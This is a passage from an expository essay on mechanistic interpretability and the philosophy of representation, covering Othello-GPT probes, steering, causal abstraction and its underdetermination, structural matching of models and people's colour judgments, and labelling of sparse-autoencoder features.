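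To find out whether the network uses this information, they adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. If it uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

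Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same network with a slightly different question. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe was now enough:

| Possible labels for a square | Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
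| Empty, black, white | Linear | 75.0% |
| Empty, black, white | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Empty, mine, yours | Linear | 99.6% |

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

s × t = +1 for a black disc, and −1 for a white disc

Suppose the activation contains s and t but not their product. A linear probe can only compute as + bt + k, where a, b and k are fixed numbers, and classify the disc as black if the result is positive. It classifies all black discs correctly only if a + b + k and −a − b + k are both positive, which requires a positive k. It classifies all white discs correctly only if a − b + k and −a + b + k are both negative, which requires a negative k. So no linear probe can classify every disc correctly. A nonlinear probe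 can compute the product from s and t, and presumably the original one did.

Decoding alone doesn't show whether the network represented colour or ownership, because both probes decode the board almost perfectly and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. Interventions are only limited help, because when black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning one of "yours" into "mine". Nanda and colleagues made this change by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, and averaged 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier method's 0.12.

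Some of the evidence does favour ownership over colour. The same "mine" direction works whichever player is about to move, so it makes the network treat a disc as black on black's turn and as white on white's turn. Nanda and colleagues also found some parts of the attention mechanism that pick out only the current player's moves and others that pick out only the opponent's. "Mine" and "yours" is a better description of how the network stores the board than "black" and "white".

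The direction could also stand for a fact about the history of the game rather than the present board. If nobody has had to miss a turn, and leaving aside the four starting discs, a disc is "mine" exactly when a player last placed or flipped it two, four or some other even number of moves ago. Similarly, every legal game stays legal if each square's name refers to the square on the opposite side of the centre, because turning the board by 180 degrees changes neither the opening position nor the rules. Nothing in the network's training favoured one of these readings over the other, and the researchers chose which corner "A1" names.

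Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of black and white as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But the law of gravity uses the square of the distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of the squared distance.

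They also found that the network's representation of the board does not fully explain its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one from which a probe could recover the complete board. It may use a simpler method for crowded boards, where most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation late in a game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. The basic finding also appears to be robust. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

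### Patching and steering

Adding the "mine" direction is an example of steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of some direction d to an activation h:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. Activation patching instead copies an activation, or part of one, from one run of the model into another.

Li, Nye and Andreas did this with their beakers. They wrote two texts that opened with the same description, then had the first beaker emptied in one text and the second beaker emptied in the other. They ran the model on both, then replaced the activations at the first text's description of the second beaker with those from the other text. No text had produced this mixture, but if the activations stand for the state of the beakers, it should represent both as empty. When T5 wrote the next instruction from the mixed activations, 75.4% of its instructions made sense with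 both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when it used either text's own activations. The patch did not fully control what the model wrote, since about a quarter of the instructions did not fit, but the change is large and in the direction the interpretation predicts.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss how much such evidence supports in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with a model's refusals as their example. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't yet show that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they are a cause of refusal, at least for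 the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also be involved, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of prompt.

The top of the ladder concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it gave harmful help. Researchers can test any proposed change by making it and running the network again on the same prompt. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires some theory of how the model works.

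Accurate decoding does not guarantee reliable steering, or vice versa. Joshi and colleagues mention cases where a linear probe is very accurate but steering along its direction does not reliably change behaviour. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) cites a property that researchers could steer but not decode. It also cites a finding that more than one steering direction may fit the evidence.

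### Testing for an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this approach to a whole procedure. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. We suspect that it first checks whether the left pair matches, then checks the right pair, and then compares the results. We can write this as an algorithm in which the variables L and R store whether the left and right pairs match.

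To test the idea, we give both the algorithm and the network the input "cat, cat, dog, dog". Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. We then take the value of L from another input, "cat, dog, dog, dog", in which the left pair does not match. Putting that value into the algorithm's first run changes its answer to no. We make the corresponding change to the network by copying the part of the activation that is supposed to hold L from the second run into the first. If the network's answer also changes to no, the algorithm has passed one test. The proportion of such tests that it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

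*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a formal version of the matching. We divide the network's variables into blocks that do not overlap, with one block for each variable in the algorithm and one for leftovers. Each block except the last has a rule that converts its state into a value of the matching variable. Since information is often spread across many neurons, researchers usually apply a reversible map φ to the activation first and make the exchange among the numbers that result. If h and h′ are the activations for the two inputs, then

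new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the block for L taken from φ(h′))

where φ⁻¹ is the same map in reverse. Researchers train φ to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. If φ is a rotation, the block for L corresponds to a fixed set of directions in the original activation.

### One small network and 45,000 explanations

This is a far more demanding test than decoding, and one might expect only one algorithm to pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to get there:

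| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm could compute "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when the first is 1 and the second is 0. Another could compute "only A" and "only B", and output 1 when either is 1. The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

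Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with just two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where either one passed every interchange test. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

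One neuron can be read as computing different functions. Suppose its activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. If we count any activation above 0.5 as a 1, the neuron computes "A or B", but if the threshold is 1.5, it computes "A and B".

Across many such networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of successful placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

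These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The neuron that computes A + B is not itself ambiguous. It gets two readings because the method forces three levels of activation into two values. A network may also contain several working circuits, in which case descriptions of different circuits don't contradict each other. But "A or B" and "only A" are different intermediate results, and a claim about what a neuron stands for depends on which one it computes. Méloux and colleagues had every weight and could try every input, so gathering more data from the network would not have helped. If one of the rival readings is right, it must be right because of something beyond the standard tests.

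### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If φ can be any reversible map, however complicated, then every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few assumptions they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation at each layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The result covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, as researchers' interventions normally do.

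In outline, φ carries out the algorithm instead of the network. Each input produces a different activation, so φ can identify the input from it and list the values that the algorithm's variables would have. Swapping some of those values gives a combination that may not belong to any single input. The inverse of φ can then map that combination to whichever activation makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer, so the algorithm passes every test.

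The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. On the task with two pairs of items, linear maps did much worse at the network's third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the relevant variables. But nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly at every layer. The most complicated map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. However, an algorithm that starts by copying the first item scored only about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps were still too small.

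They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the test sentences, two people such as Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Such maps could also align it with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learn the task. In the largest model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, whereas a large nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start.

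### Ways of narrowing the choice

Given these results, causal abstraction is useful only with some further condition. The most common one is to allow only linear maps. This would rule out the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, and it makes sense if models encode most things linearly, though there is growing evidence that they encode some things nonlinearly. In the Othello case, a preference for linear codes would have led researchers to find that the network encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours". But a researcher who looked only for linear codes of black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent the board.

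*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps can link unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations carry less of this risk, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

A better safeguard is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, it scored low. The map had apparently memorised the names instead of finding a general variable for their order. This test is effective at exposing maps that perform the computation themselves rather than find it in the model, and it is fairly easy to run. But it cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both fit every input, as in the "exclusive or" network.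 The nonlinear maps also generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

Researchers could also prefer simpler explanations. For probes, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs more bits, so it scores worse without a separate control task. For circuits, researchers could choose the explanation with the fewest components. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

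According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's conditions for a pattern of activation to represent a property are that it carries information about the property, that the system uses that information to perform its task, and that the pattern can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three as its test for a representation. They are much stricter than the weakest sense of "representation" in *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how different fields use the word. In that sense, your heart rate represents your excitement just because the two are correlated.

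The Othello network does well by this standard. The probes show that its activations carry information about the discs, and the interventions show that it uses this information to choose moves. The network can also make errors. If the activation for a square encodes "mine" when the disc is the opponent's, and the network then predicts a move that would be legal only if the disc were its own, it is natural to say that the network has got the board wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats errors similarly. Suppose an algorithm almost fits a network that compares shapes. If the network enters the state for "same" and then gives a wrong answer, we can explain the answer by saying that the network misrepresented two different shapes as the same.

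The condition of use also rules out networks with random weights. Their activations carry plenty of information about the input, but that information can't help them perform the task, because they don't perform it. The condition helps much less with the "exclusive or" network, where each successful placement picks out a state that carries the right information and has the right effects. "Mine" and "last changed an even number of moves ago" also meet the condition equally well, because they are true of the same discs.

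*Representation in large language models* objects to parts of the list. Harding ties representation to a particular task, so a state might represent a property when the model translates a text but not when it summarises it. That makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. The paper also drops the condition of possible error, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own. But without that condition, it is hard to rule out contents like "water or gin".

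Another response is to claim less. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers report all the hypotheses their evidence cannot tell apart, which they call an equivalence class, and claim to have identified only the class. A new kind of intervention may later split a class that older methods could not, just as a magnet can distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same. This is sensible advice for underdetermination because researchers who follow it report exactly what remains open. If no possible intervention would split the class, they can either say that the content is indeterminate or look for the answer outside the network.

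### Whether two models share an explanation

It may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to explain how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test for this, they make variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network resembles the other network's variants about as closely as it resembles its own, the two get a high score, up to 1.

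They first tested the method on networks whose procedures they already knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. They designed six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure got high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the method also detected broader similarities.

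They then studied the task of completing sentences with the right name. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes solve it one way and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

The method has some of the difficulties described earlier. It measures similarity with linear transformations, so it may miss a resemblance between models that encode the same variables nonlinearly. To make the variants, someone must first decide which components matter, and Méloux and colleagues showed that this question can have many answers. The method also compares procedures rather than contents. A perfect score would mean that two models handle the names in the same way, but it would not show whether their states were about people,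 names or tokens.

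## Whether relations among internal states settle what they stand for

Probes and interventions usually test for one property at a time, such as who owns a disc in Othello. Some researchers think an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the other states, so they study the whole pattern of relations.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply a form of inferential-role theory to models. One of their examples is the postage stamp. Most of us picture a small piece of paper, but a country could have stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the term refers to cannot determine the concept. A stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered,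 which connects the concept to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model these connections because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts but not others. They also hold that the only way to tell which meanings a model has is to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because its design, training data and training objective don't reveal them. If they are correct, interpretability researchers are right to look for meanings in a model's internal states.

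The stamp example is a good argument against the idea that a concept is a list of its instances, but it doesn't show that relations are enough by themselves, because "letter" and "payment" also need meanings. The same difficulty arises with another of Piantadosi and Hill's examples, their claim that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Suppose a network has two states, 1 and 0, and an operation that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The operation is "and" if 1 stands for true, but it is "or" if 1 stands for false, because it then gives false only when both inputs are false. Adding a "not" operation wouldn't settle which reading is right, because "not" swaps the two states on both readings.

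### Any collection of the right size

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman explained that two collections have the same structure when we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

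Newman objected that we say almost nothing about the world if we claim only that *some* relation gives it a certain structure. Take a ring of four people, each of whom knows only the two next to them. A spoon, a cloud, the number 7 and Napoleon have the same structure if we define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the cloud, the cloud and 7, 7 and Napoleon, and Napoleon and the spoon. We could do this with any four things, so we learn only how many things there are from the claim. To say something informative, we have to specify the relation.

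Researchers can specify a relation between a model's internal states, such as the distance between two activations, but they also have to specify a relation between the things those states are supposed to stand for. For example, they might claim that the distances between a model's states for colours match how different the colours look to people. That claim could be false, whereas the claim that the states and the colours share a structure under some relation or other is empty. Specifying the relation also blocks most of the reinterpretations in Putnam's permutation argument, which changes what relation terms refer to along with what names refer to.

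*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that suitable relations exist, which tells us no more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know the structure of the actual relations even though we don't know which objects stand in them. Studies that match models with one another or with people aim at this second kind of knowledge. But specifying a relation such as perceived similarity goes beyond pure structure. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of the original view. Interpretability researchers can accept that, as long as they don't claim that internal relations alone settle what the states stand for.

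### When only one matching fits

Once we have specified the relations, we can ask whether they determine which item in one system corresponds to which item in another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′ the distances in the second. A matching m pairs each item i with an item m(i) in the second system. It is perfect if

D(i, j) = D′(m(i), m(j)) for every pair i, j

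Suppose a perfect matching pairs the items of two systems one to one and preserves every distance. If we can rearrange the items of the first system without changing any distance, then doing so before applying the matching gives another perfect matching. Conversely, if there are two perfect matchings, going from the first system to the second by one and back by the other rearranges the first system without changing any distance. The number of perfect matchings therefore equals the number of such rearrangements, counting the one that leaves every item in place. The distances determine the matching exactly when that is the only such rearrangement.

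Here are three versions of a ring of four colours, each to be matched with an unlabelled copy of itself:

| Distance between | Even ring | One gap widened | Two gaps widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yellow and green | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue and red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and green | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow and blue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Perfect matchings (of 24 possible)** | 8 | 2 | 1 |

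We can turn the even ring to any of four positions and also flip it over, which gives eight perfect matchings. One of them swaps red and green and leaves yellow and blue alone, because red and green are both 1 away from yellow and 1 away from blue. Widening the gap between red and yellow leaves two matchings, the correct one and one that swaps red with yellow and green with blue. Widening the gap between yellow and green as well, but by less, leaves only the correct one. Yellow is then the only colour next to both widened gaps, red is across the wider gap from yellow, green is across the other, and blue is the remaining colour.

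Real measurements contain errors, so researchers look for the matching with the smallest total squared difference between distances. Suppose the copy of the last ring has its red–yellow distance measured as 1.3 instead of 1.5 and its yellow–green distance as 1.4 instead of 1.2. The correct matching has a total of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The matching that swaps red and green has a total of only 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so researchers would choose the wrong one. The method is reliable only when the structure's asymmetries are large compared with the measurement errors.

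### Matching images with words

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether models' representations are lopsided enough for distances alone to match images with words. They took ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, and averaged a vision model's representations of many photographs of each kind. They did the same with a language model's representations of short texts about each kind. They then searched for the matching between the two sets of averages that best preserved the distances within each set, without using any known image-text pairs. With only ten kinds, they could check every possible matching.

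Random matching would get 10% right on average, and most of the models did better. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text, did best, getting up to 80% right on one set of photographs and up to 100% on a sharper set of the same ten kinds. When Schnaus and colleagues had a program sort unlabelled photographs into clusters and then matched the clusters with words, up to 51.1% of the photographs received the right word.

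Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger problems, with classes chosen from sets of 100. Accuracy was often high with fewer than 40 classes and fell as they added more. But they used the correct pairing to choose classes that would match well, so the results show that such groups of classes exist but don't show that someone without the answers could find them. They name symmetry as a limit of the approach, along with abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which has no obvious photograph.

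### Translating between text models

A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Different models produce incompatible embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to translate between them. For each pair of models, they used a million embeddings from each, with no passage appearing in both sets.

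Jha and colleagues trained the translator to produce embeddings that a second network, itself trained to detect translations, could not distinguish from genuine ones. They also trained it to preserve the relations between passages and to return an embedding nearly unchanged after translating it into the other model's form and back. Because this kind of training is unstable, they kept the best of several attempts.

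They then checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the right one than to any other in a batch, which for ordinary text contained 8,192 passages. On new text of the kind used in training, the translators succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time across 20 combinations of models. They often did much worse on medical records, as these four examples show:

| Translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
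|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

GTE and Stella are an easy case, because their embeddings of ordinary text already match without translation. On medical records, the translated embeddings were closer to correct than the failures suggest. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.85 between Granite's translated embeddings and the correct GTE ones on medical records, close to the 0.87 on ordinary text. Presumably medical records are so similar that a small error is enough to select the wrong patient's record. Relations among embeddings can therefore identify a text's topic without identifying the exact text.

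### Colours in people and in GPT-4

Colour is a demanding test because many colours have close neighbours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate how different pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours in all. They then compared groups of 128 people, using a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. The method looks for a table of weights, Γ, that minimises

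Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

where the sum runs over all colours i and j in the first group and k and l in the second. Γ(i, k) is the weight given to matching colour i with colour k. If the weights match i with k and j with l, the formula penalises any difference between the two distances. The method doesn't use the names of the colours, which serve only to check the result afterwards.

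*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, compared people with two language models and two standard mathematical colour spaces. About 1.1% of colours would match by chance.

| Systems compared | Study | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
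| Two groups with typical vision | 2025 | 51% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 2025 | 57% |
| Typical and colour-blind groups | 2025 | 3.8% |
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 2024 | 91.4% |
| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 11.8% |
| Typical vision and the RGB colour space | 2024 | 5.4% |
| Typical vision and the LAB colour space | 2024 | 4.3% |
| Colour-blind people and GPT-4 | 2024 | 1.1% |

In the comparisons between two groups with typical vision, the right colour was among the top five candidates 94% of the time, so most of the errors were probably between similar shades. The failure to match typical with colour-blind groups is more surprising, because in one such comparison the two sets of distances had a fairly high correlation (0.66). But reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the other, and this local difference was probably enough to prevent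 a match. The LAB colour space also correlated well with people's ratings (0.71, against 0.77 for GPT-4) and still could not be matched with them. A high correlation between two patterns therefore doesn't guarantee that the patterns can be used to identify individual items.

GPT-4's 91.4% does not mean that it is more like people than people are like one another, because the 2024 study averaged the ratings of all the participants with typical vision, while the 2025 study used groups of 128, whose averages contain more error. The result concerns GPT-4's answers rather than its internal states, because the researchers had no access to its activations. They gave it computer colour codes and asked for ratings. GPT-4 may also have learned partly from images.

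Matching one group with another can hide differences between individuals. Each participant in the 2025 study rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs, too few to match one person with another. Zimnicki and Rogers built a separate colour map for each participant from judgments of 58 colours, and a person's own map predicted that person's other judgments better than other people's maps did.

Matching has had mixed results beyond colour. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared people's judgments of 1,854 objects with vision models. CLIP, trained on captioned images, matched people's judgments well, but a version of SimCLR, trained on images alone, matched none of the objects correctly. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people's visual judgments of materials matched their verbal descriptions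 by broad category but not item by item.

### Whether models converge on one representation

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation for successful matches, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if the models differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, and that the representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Jha and colleagues present their translators as evidence for a stronger version, in which the shared structure is enough to learn a translation without any paired examples. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

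Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores regardless of what they represent. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which items were paired across two networks, which shows the scores that chance alone would produce. After the correction, the growth in similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole pattern of relations. The networks' representations still matched in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

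Matching can be harder without the distances. In all three versions of the colour ring, each colour has the same two nearest neighbours, so comparing neighbours alone would leave all eight matchings possible. With thousands of items, neighbourhoods are usually irregular enough to rule out most swaps. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures compare different things at different scales, so it is not obvious how to interpret the contrast between them.

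Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of Gröger and colleagues' result. Researchers often compare many layers and keep the highest score. Shi and colleagues show that correcting this score can by itself make the growth in global similarity disappear. They conclude that whether models converge globally remains open, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

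Even if models do agree, reality may not be the reason. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, found that untrained models were more alike (0.864 on a common measure of similarity) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models were most alike on problems they failed to solve. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and data. That explanation may go too far, since untrained networks could resemble one another just because they change their input very little, and training could replace this resemblance with a more interesting one. But the findings are a good reason not to treat a high score as a sign of shared knowledge.

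Matches between images and words are better evidence of a common source than matches between two text models, which may have learned from many of the same web pages. DINOv2 learned from no text, so where its representations of cats and aeroplanes match a language model's, the match presumably reflects something about cats and aeroplanes, though people's choices of what to photograph and write about may also contribute. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis also needs an account of what fixes a representation's content. Without one, two models might share a pattern that fits "water or gin" as well as "water".

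### Using one system to interpret another

Jha and colleagues warn that an attacker with a stolen database of embeddings could use their method to find out what the original documents were about. In one example, they recovered the topic of an email. The method translates the stolen embeddings into those of a second model. This reveals the content because the attacker can run the second model on any text and see which embedding it produces. If nobody knew which texts produced the second model's embeddings, the method would only turn one set of uninterpreted numbers into another.

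The colour studies rely on prior knowledge in the same way. We know that the participants' ratings are about colours because the experimenters showed them the colours. If a model's states matched those ratings, we would have good reason to label one state "red", at least if the label is meant to describe its place among the other states. The match would not show that the model has anything like the experience of red. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary for two people to have the same experience, but not sufficient. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also denies that language models must see colours just because their similarity ratings match ours. A match would not settle reference either, since the networks on Earth and Twin Earth match perfectly even if their words for water refer to different liquids.

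Relations can still greatly reduce how much we need to learn from other sources. In the even ring, learning which state stands for red cuts the eight matchings to two, and then learning which stands for yellow leaves one. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which a few examples connecting words to things were enough for language models to align the rest of their structure with the real structure.

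Piantadosi and Hill could reply that if a concept's meaning is mostly its role, two models with matching roles already share that meaning, whatever their states refer to. That would be a good answer to whether the models mean the same thing, but to say what they mean, we would still have to match one of them with a system we already understand, usually ourselves. Someone who matches two uninterpreted models may learn that state 12 in one corresponds to state 40 in the other, but not whether either state is about red.

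## Describing internal states in words

People understand ordinary language best, so many researchers try to describe internal states in English. Some label each part of an activation, and others train a second model to describe the whole activation.

### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted internal code. In a sparse autoencoder, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it, training penalises the network for having many units of the code active at once. The network learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates each activation h by a sum of a few of them:

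h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, and each f, which cannot be negative, is the strength of one feature. In a common version, training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of features, so most of the strengths end up at zero.

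The dictionary can contain more directions than an activation has numbers. For example, the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) point to the corners of a triangle, so two numbers can represent three features if only one is active at a time. Many researchers think language models store features in overlapping directions like this, which would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

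Training rewards reconstruction, whether or not a person could understand the features. Researchers label the features after training. They collect the passages in which a feature is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. To test the label, they give it to a language model, ask it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word of other passages, and compare the predictions with the actual responses.

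The best-known label, "the Golden Gate Bridge", describes a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they raised the feature's strength to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Rhee notes that a model can connect the name "Golden Gate Bridge" with a particular bridge, a city, a look, a history and a set of human practices. A pile of passages about the bridge involves most of these at once, so several labels would fit:

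| Rival label | Input that would help separate it from "the Golden Gate Bridge" |
|---|---|
| The name "Golden Gate Bridge" | A photograph of the bridge with no writing in it |
| Large red suspension bridges | A photograph of the similar 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon |
| Sights of San Francisco | A passage about Alcatraz that leaves out the bridge |
| Tourists' writing about the bridge | An engineer's report on its cables |
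| Talk about the bridge | None that is obvious |

The response to pictures counts against the first rival hypothesis. Someone could also test the next three, although a weak response to Alcatraz would raise the question of how much response is enough. The last is harder to exclude because every text about the bridge is also talk about it. Amplifying the feature doesn't settle the matter either, just as it didn't for the water pattern.

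### How well the labels hold up

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. As Šekrst and Geld report, the researchers warned that this test cannot distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely accompanies it, and that a high-scoring label may fail on different data.

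Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring labels more strictly. They asked whether each neuron responded to all and only the texts its label described, and whether changing the neuron affected the model as its label suggested. Even these labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the expected effect.

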